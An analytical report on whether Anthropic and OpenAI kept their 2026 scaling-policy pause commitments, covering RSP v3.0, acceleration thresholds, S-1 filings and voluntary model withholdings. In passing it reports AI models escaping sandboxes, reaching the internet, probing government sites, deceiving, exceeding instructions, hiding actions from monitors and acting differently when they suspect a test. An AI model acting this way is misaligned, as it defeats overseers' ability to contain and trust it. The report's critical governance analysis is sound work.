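Surveys of this kind are useful evidence because people who work with a model every day learn things that benchmarks miss, such as whether they would trust it with a week of unsupervised work. But the question they are judging affects how freely their employer can use and sell its product. Their answers also depend on how the survey describes an entry-level researcher and how much extra software it allows them to imagine around the model. With few respondents, one or two people can change the result. A company that goes back to those who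 answered yes, to check that they understood the question, also needs to go back to those who answered no, because either group may have misunderstood it.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for automated AI research. Its policy called for a stronger finding, that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A company that finds it hard to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold has arguably already failed to meet that standard.

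Anthropic did not strictly follow its rule in determining whether the threshold had been crossed, but this mattered less than it might have because the company did most of what a positive finding would have required. It had been running ASL-3 protections for its relevant models since May 2025. With Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not depend only on subjective judgements. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The report on Opus 4.6, then the model Anthropic used most internally, covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered.

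Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the lower level altogether.

### What version 3.0 took away

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. When it revised the policy in 2024, it restated that promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise covered every threshold, including the one for AI research.

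Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the lists is wide for automated AI research. The recommendations call for a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. They also call for a strong argument that the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not do so, and that the models themselves are unlikely to. Anthropic's own plan contains useful work, but no standard of safety that the work must reach before training continues:

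- ambitious research projects on security
- an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats from staff or models
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and motives
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its reward programme do.

Three procedures replaced the old trigger. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous the company's models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a Risk Report if it both covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the AI research threshold, and has had so much cut from its public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

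These procedures can change what a company does, or at least what it publishes. The first Risk Report concluded that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR, which had seen non-public material, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. By 8 May, in an updated review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed. This was a real check on the company's reasoning that version 3.0 did not yet require. But a reviewer who disagrees with Anthropic can only publish the disagreement, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

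### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 has an appendix on competitors, which keeps a conditional form of the pause promise.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
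| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

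The table does not cover what seems to be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one serious competitor cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

The appendix also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards under version 2.2 if it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but under version 3.0 it does not have to delay if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence about all of them will be rare.

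In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 uses stronger wording, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not apply. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken a promise to consider pausing, though the promise may well be sincere.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, with models entering a "zone of ambiguity" where tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade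 governments and other companies to act, but the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

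The argument about competition is the strongest of these. It would justify some form of exception to the rule, but not obviously the rule's removal. The 2025 policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In version 3.0 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, a responsible developer pausing while others continued, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the rule and used the exception if a rival triggered it.

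The ambiguity argument is a weaker defence of the change, because the old policy had an answer to ambiguity. Anthropic pointed out that where it was uncertain, it had taken the precautionary course and added the safeguards. Ambiguity did undermine the hope of convincing other people. Anthropic deserves some credit for refusing to keep the old promise in form only, by defining the next levels of safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected that option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

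### The charge that Anthropic withdrew a promise people relied on

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Many people close to Anthropic had understood it that way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post defending the rewrite, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject. The critic said they had contrasted it with vaguer promises about not advancing the state of AI, and had asked the critic to hold the company to it. The critic exempted Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, noting that Karnofsky had written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments.

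In his defence of Anthropic, Karnofsky cited its general power to revise the policy and also pointed out that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a poor one to people who say they relied on what they heard. If employees described the policy as binding, they either misunderstood it or oversold it, because the text allowed the company to drop those commitments. Recollections in a comment thread cannot show how common such descriptions were.

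Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advised readers to plan accordingly. That is accurate for most of it. Anthropic does commit to publishing reports, submitting some of them to review and logging every change, but these commitments govern what it says about its models and don't restrict whether it trains them.

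### A factor of 1.97

By the summer of 2026, the evidence had shifted from what a single model could do to how fast the whole company was progressing. Anthropic's August Risk Report described signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly but had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one.

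The threshold is a factor of 2, and the report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, an outside reviewer, examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

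The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the figure cannot establish whether the threshold was met. With an estimate this close, the result could depend on the wording of the test. Anthropic had narrowed that wording on 8 July, one week before the date the report applied to. It published its reason, and no public evidence shows that the change affected the result. But when a company narrows the definition of a threshold that its own figures are approaching, outsiders need to see the result under both definitions.

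METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the broad conclusion METR could publish: Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

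### What the November filing disclosed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describing its business and its risks. Zinner compared the versions and found that Anthropic changed one passage twice in 15 days.

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
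- On 2 November, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold.
- On 10 November, in the second amendment, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

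Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The determination therefore does not contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, which assessed only that model and found that it had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Version 3.4 allows a determination based on expectations because it counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect".

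Zinner makes a good case for allowing it. Benchmark results trail the research behind them, so a company that waits for a clear trend in the scores will decide too late. But the determination then rests on forecasts that outsiders cannot check. The filing did not identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expected from them or the date, and METR could not publish some of the evidence, including forecasts.

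The declaration deserves some weight as a sign of good faith. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold in July and had a defensible argument in November that no current model met it, but declared it met anyway. Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that a laboratory whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event, but Anthropic did not do so here.

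However, the declaration committed Anthropic to less than OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical committed OpenAI to, since that finding triggered a written duty to halt development. The declaration also appeared in a document where companies have reason to disclose any risk that investors might later sue over. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

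### The duties that followed

Anthropic was not automatically required to pause. Its plan for this threshold applied, which includes research projects, monitoring and alignment tests, but much of that work was already under way and the policy sets no deadline for the rest. Anthropic promised further reports in the filing and wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Whether the other duties began depends mainly on how the policy defines its terms. External review is compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, though a review requested by the Trust may be private. If Anthropic met the threshold through its expectations, and Mythos 5.2 itself falls short, there may be no highly capable model yet, and review would be compulsory only if the Trust requested it. Anthropic must also publish an analysis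 within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but a finding about the company's future does not trigger that deadline. METR had already reviewed the August report, so Anthropic was ahead of the external review requirement.

The appendix on competitors comes closer, because its first promise covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that nobody else was about to develop one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as Anthropic telling investors that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this cannot also believe that it is safely ahead of everyone else. The second promise would apply if every rival about to develop such a model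 could show that its models were safe, and Anthropic has not publicly claimed strong evidence of that.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow the pace of improving its models. According to Mowshowitz, the filing made clear that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. This is consistent with version 3.4. A developer that keeps training after such a determination is not breaking the policy in force.

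### Honoured, broken or never tested

The old pause promise was never tested on this threshold, because no occasion arose on which Anthropic had to stop. The company therefore did not honour the promise, but it did not break it in a sense that a court or an auditor would recognise either. The 2025 policy allowed amendments, Anthropic published the new version with its reasons, and at that time it had not determined that any model had crossed the threshold.

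Calling the promise "never tested" is too generous if it suggests that the occasion for a test never arose. If version 2.2 had still applied in July, Anthropic would have had to show that its models were sufficiently far from dramatic acceleration. It could hardly have done so with an estimate just short of a doubling and outside reviewers who thought crossing the threshold plausible. It would then have needed the higher level's safeguards, which were still largely undefined. It could have finished them quickly, stopped training more capable models, or amended the policy under public scrutiny. The old wording differed from the new, so none of this is certain, but the promise was probably less than five months from imposing a real burden on Anthropic.

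The timing can be read in Anthropic's favour. It was better to change the rule in February than in July, because the company did not yet have a model that it had found to be over the threshold, and people who disliked the change had time to object. OpenAI, by contrast, was still rewriting its framework after warning that Astra might be Critical. But Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected the promise to constrain it. It foresaw that the higher levels would be hard to meet, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached them.

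Anthropic's old promise should be recorded as "withdrawn before the test", separately from both compliance and breach. The withdrawal should reduce confidence in Anthropic's later promises about pausing, though less than a breach would, because the company announced the change openly and did not claim that the old promise still held. Version 3.4 should have a separate entry. Anthropic has met that version's condition and must explain in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold and whether it is meeting the matching safety standard.

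## Restraint that no threshold required: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra and the pauses after incidents

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model and paused some training, but neither cited a capability threshold that required it to. These episodes are easy to mistake for developers honouring a trigger, because a voluntary stop looks much like an obligatory one from outside.

### Claude Mythos Preview

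In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

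Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction, because none of the promises to delay that remained in it after the February rewrite depended on a model's hacking ability. Anthropic could still hold a model back for other reasons, and it did so here.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Whether this ended the withholding depends on what Anthropic was withholding. Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, but if the concern was a level of ability, Anthropic released that level about two months later, with access to part of it restricted. Under a written trigger, outsiders could have compared the June safeguards with a release condition set in advance, but a voluntary restriction doesn't need such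 a condition.

### Why "not released" does not mean "not used"

Many people would describe Mythos Preview as unreleased, even though *Project Glasswing* was a limited release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) avoids this confusion by defining deployment to include releasing a system to certain users "or applying it to certain real-world tasks", and by allowing for many types and degrees of deployment. By that definition, a developer deploys a model when it gives the model to a few partners or when its own engineers use the model to write code.

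Restricting a release mainly reduces misuse, because the developer can choose its users and watch them closely, but some risks remain. A thief can steal the weights of a model that has no customers. A partner's employee can misuse the model, or lose control of an account with access to it. The developer can use the model to build a stronger one, which is the concern behind thresholds for automated AI research. The model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

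Internal use can even be more dangerous than external use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. The internal model that OpenAI suspended in July, after it took unwanted actions, shows how ability and risk grow together. OpenAI credited that model with work leading to the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to IT Brief UK, the persistence that let it work for long periods also gave it more chances to do things its users had not authorised.

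However, OpenAI discovered those failures only because its own staff were using the model under monitoring. A ban on all internal use would remove one way developers learn what a model does before customers have it.

Company rules have been slow to reflect this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models deployed outside the company but covers internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and adds protection against large-scale misuse once customers use them. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. A promise to "withhold" a model is much clearer if it names the stage at which the model must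 stop.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and later widened the pause. According to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to produce output.

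This pause was broader than the partial one in August, but its scope is still unclear. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Under the report's narrower wording, staff could have kept using those models for plain conversation. Neither statement listed the models, and customers kept access to GPT-6 Astra.

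In its November account, OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but on 20 September it stopped only the affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt development on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites. The wider pause therefore lasted between six and eleven days.

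OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. This is a better release condition than many in the published frameworks because an auditor could check both parts. OpenAI was looser in its statement to the Associated Press, where it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that depends on the company's own confidence.

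In the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project released updated versions and published a record of the flaw after OpenAI disclosed it. This is useful evidence that the testing was serious because it doesn't depend only on OpenAI's own account.

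On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for 22 days anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

OpenAI met its own conditions if its account is accurate, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the containment now works. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production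 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that outsiders can find problems the company has missed, though it came before the pause and so is not evidence that the October repairs failed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was in force, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

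OpenAI had been aiming for a model that needed less supervision. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain said the new version had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

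These three headlines use "shelves", "cancels" and "delays" for the same decision, and each word is defensible. OpenAI abandoned the release of this version. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model, the underlying system that later training shapes into a product, for future versions of GPT-6.

Jackson reports that GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models, but OpenAI's public explanation did not say what score would have met its "bar". On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, that model had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have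 met the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to "motivated reasoning", in which the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

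Anthropic said its repairs included a system that scans a model's actions as they happen, blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also said it had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. But the pause was already over when Anthropic disclosed it, and the phrases "several weeks" and "unreleased models" are too vague to measure its length or scope.

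In mid-August Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the training pause began soon after the July incidents, Anthropic may have been pausing some training while it made that argument. The pause and the argument are compatible if the paused models were not its most capable ones, or if Anthropic meant only that it did not need a general halt. But a reader in August would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was not pausing at all.

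### Whether a written rule applied

| Episode | Nearest written rule | Reason the developer gave | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April | None that depended on hacking ability | A leap in hacking ability | April |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer | A statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" | Two incidents in tests | Around 1 September, after the pause |
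| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | Safeguards for Critical models during development | A gap in its network restrictions | 25 September for the pause, 23 October for the restart |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Safeguards for Critical models before release | The model did not meet "the bar" | 28 September, first from the press |

No binding rule required either of Anthropic's decisions. The OpenAI cases are less clear, because one of the company's written rules may have applied even though OpenAI did not use that rule to explain its actions.

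OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, so a stronger successor was probably Critical too and covered by the framework's release rule. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra had relied heavily on the model's good behaviour, and would be much weaker for a version that deceived people more and exceeded its instructions. The rule may therefore have required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI did not announce that the model was Critical or that its safeguards fell short of the framework, and "the bar" could equally have been a product standard.

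A similar argument applies to the September pause. OpenAI wrote that its safety case for the training run had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Once that assumption proved false, the company had reason to doubt that it was meeting its duty to protect Critical models during development. But that duty does not specify what must stop when a safeguard fails. OpenAI presented the September pause as a response to the safeguard gap, whereas in August it had cited the Critical threshold.

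On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. When it resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, the requirement was only a proposal, so the restart could not break it. If OpenAI had already made the documentation compulsory, outsiders could have asked whether it existed when training resumed.

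### Other reasons to hold back

Safety may have been the main motive in all four cases, but it was not the only reason these companies had to stop.

OpenAI's shortage of computing power is a weak explanation for its September pause. A company short of computing power does give up less by postponing another demanding model, and on 11 September Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing users of its Astra models. But the pause was short, and OpenAI spent part of it on red-teaming that itself used a lot of computing power.

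Product quality better explains why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or does more than they asked, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have held it back. OpenAI had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the decision. Releasing some models to selected partners first is a commercial habit at both companies, which may also have made the restriction on Mythos Preview easier.

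Political pressure was strong but conflicting. Lawmakers wanted AI companies to slow down and build protections, and OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a wish to please the White House seems an unlikely reason for withholding the model.

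Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to seem the most attentive to safety without losing customers. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. Jackson expected critics to dismiss the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as publicity, but noted that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Those reactions make the publicity explanation less convincing.

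### Whether restraint is evidence that a trigger would hold

One reason to take these episodes as evidence is that both companies accepted commercial losses. OpenAI gave up a major launch just before its annual developer conference, and Anthropic limited the market for a model that many customers would have paid for. A company that accepts such losses voluntarily might also accept them when a rule requires it. The episodes also show practical ability, since stopping a large training operation takes monitoring, a chain of command and staff who are willing to report bad news. After its September pause, OpenAI described a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A company without these capabilities might fail to honour a trigger even if it wanted to.

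The case against counting voluntary restraint is that the developer chooses its timing, scope and length, and will tend to stop when stopping seems worthwhile. A trigger matters most when the developer thinks otherwise, perhaps because a rival is about to launch or because its managers consider the threshold badly drawn. Voluntary pauses are weak evidence of what it would do then.

Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to keep its rules even when they are inconvenient or only when they are convenient. After a public and embarrassing incident, both kinds of developer would probably pause, say 90% of the time for the first and 75% for the second. A pause should then raise the observer's confidence that the developer is the first kind from 50% to only about 55%. If a model instead crosses a written threshold without the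 public knowing, just before a valuable launch, the first kind might stop 90% of the time and the second only 20%. In that case, stopping should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 82%.

By this reasoning, the pauses after incidents are the weakest evidence of the four. Both companies had already suffered a public failure, and continuing without repairs would have been reckless even on commercial grounds. An X user known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but asked the industry to act "proactively" next time, before a loss of control. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence because Anthropic and OpenAI acted on what they found in a model before releasing it to the public, which is much closer to what a trigger requires.

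Some evidence also suggests that a company can value restraint and still dislike being bound to it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April suggests that it was sincere about the danger. But in February it had withdrawn its general promise to pause, which suggests that it wanted to judge each case for itself, and a trigger exists to limit that kind of judgement. In comments to Nolan about both companies' pauses, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler similarly asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

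### Why it does not count as a trigger honoured

A developer can honour a rule only if it could also have broken it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, critics could have called the decision dangerous, but no threshold in its policy barred the release because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic could also have decided against its summer pause without breaking its promise, which was only to consider one.

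Counting voluntary restraint as compliance would also distort a developer's record. A company that paused three times voluntarily and then ignored the only trigger it ever reached would seem to have kept its word three times out of four, although it had honoured none of its triggers. Worse, a company could improve its score by deleting its rules and then showing occasional restraint, and it would get the same credit as a rival that had committed to rules in advance and followed them.

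The GPT-6.1 Astra decision belongs with the voluntary cases for now, but it is the one most likely to need reclassifying. It would become an example of a withholding rule that worked if OpenAI published a dated record showing that its Safety Advisory Group had judged the model Critical and its safeguards insufficient for release.

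## How to decide whether a trigger was honoured

Each dispute was about a different part of a rule. For Astra, the doubt was whether OpenAI stopped enough. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it was whether the rule applied at all. For Claude Opus 4, it was whether Anthropic met the standard it had promised or only the one it had just rewritten. Six questions cover all of these doubts, and they are best applied to one rule at a time because a developer can honour one rule and break another with the same release.

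1. Which text was in force when the evidence arrived?
2. Did the model meet the condition, did the developer merely fail to exclude it, or did the developer argue it away?
3. Did the required action cover everything the rule names, and did it come in time?
4. Did it last until the developer had shown that the release condition held?
5. Did the rule change between the evidence and the response?
6. Did the response cost the developer anything it would not have borne anyway?

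### Running the tests

The best date for the evidence is the day the developer first has results it cannot dismiss. The date of the formal determination is less reliable because the developer can postpone it. For Astra, that first day is 6 August 2026, the night before the public warning. Anthropic never said when it first had such results for Claude Opus 4, so a judge has to work with a range of dates that ends at the release and probably begins while the older text was still in force.

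"Not excluded" needs to be a separate answer because frameworks attach different duties to it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, it carried the same duties as a positive finding. At Google, it can lead to an alert. OpenAI's halt rule does not mention it.

A developer argues a condition away when it has evidence that the condition has been met but explains why that evidence should not count. The explanation may be right. It is more believable if the developer then gathered evidence that could have contradicted it, and if the developer would have raised the same doubt about a reassuring result. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because it had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. A developer's finding that a model has crossed a threshold therefore deserves more trust than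 a finding that it has not.

To assess scope, a judge can list every activity the rule names and check whether the developer stopped or withheld each one. If the wording is as loose as "further development", a fair reading covers at least any work that makes the dangerous model more capable. Response time should be measured from when the evidence that the trigger was met appears, and it is reasonable to allow a few days to shut down large computing jobs safely.

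Whether a pause lasted long enough depends on what the developer had shown before it resumed. A release condition can be met without anyone having demonstrated it, and a late announcement makes it hard to tell whether the demonstration or the restart came first. OpenAI disclosed its August restart after four days and its October restart after 22.

Safeguards that replace a pause also have to stay on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report itself, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the models that screen requests and answers, and revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so a developer can evidently fall short of its own standard without knowing it.

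An assessor can test a rule change by applying the old text to the same facts. The change did no harm if the result is the same, but if the old text would have required more, complying with the new text does not count as keeping the original promise.

Unlike the other tests, the test of what a developer gave up to comply never changes the verdict. A developer whose safeguards were ready has complied as fully as one that lost a product launch. But the size of the sacrifice affects how much readers can infer from the verdict about how the developer will act next time.

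Extra cost is also hard to measure. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode by listing safety measures that had been commercially costly to Anthropic, including the delay of Mythos. He accepted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. Costs incurred for those other reasons should not count as extra.

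### Six verdicts

- Honoured in full: the condition was met, or the developer treated it as met, and the developer did everything the text in force required, on time and for long enough.
- Honoured in part: the developer did a substantial share of what the rule required but fell short in scope, timing or duration.
- Complied only with an amended rule: the developer's conduct fits a text that it changed after the evidence arrived, or shortly before it had to act, and nothing shows that the conduct fits the earlier text. The developer must have used its own amendment procedure.
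- Not honoured: the condition was met and the developer did not take the required action.
- Never tested: no binding rule required the action, or the condition did not occur while the rule stood.
- Cannot be determined: the public record lacks a fact on which the verdict depends.

Many of the missing facts are known only to the developer. If it could easily publish such a fact and does not, the verdict should not be "honoured in full", but its silence does not prove a breach.

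### The cases compared

The first column gives the text against which to judge each case. "Contested" marks the entries on which reasonable judges would differ.

| Case, rule and text in force | Condition | Required action | Rule changed first? | Extra cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: halt development (OpenAI, April 2025) | Not excluded on 7 August, met by 1 September | Some training stopped and some continued | No | Yes | Honoured in part (contested) |
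| Astra: safeguards during development (same text) | As above | Many measures, few published results | No | Yes | Cannot be determined |
| Astra: safeguards before release (same text) | Met | In place, in OpenAI's judgement | No | Yes | Honoured in full (contested) |
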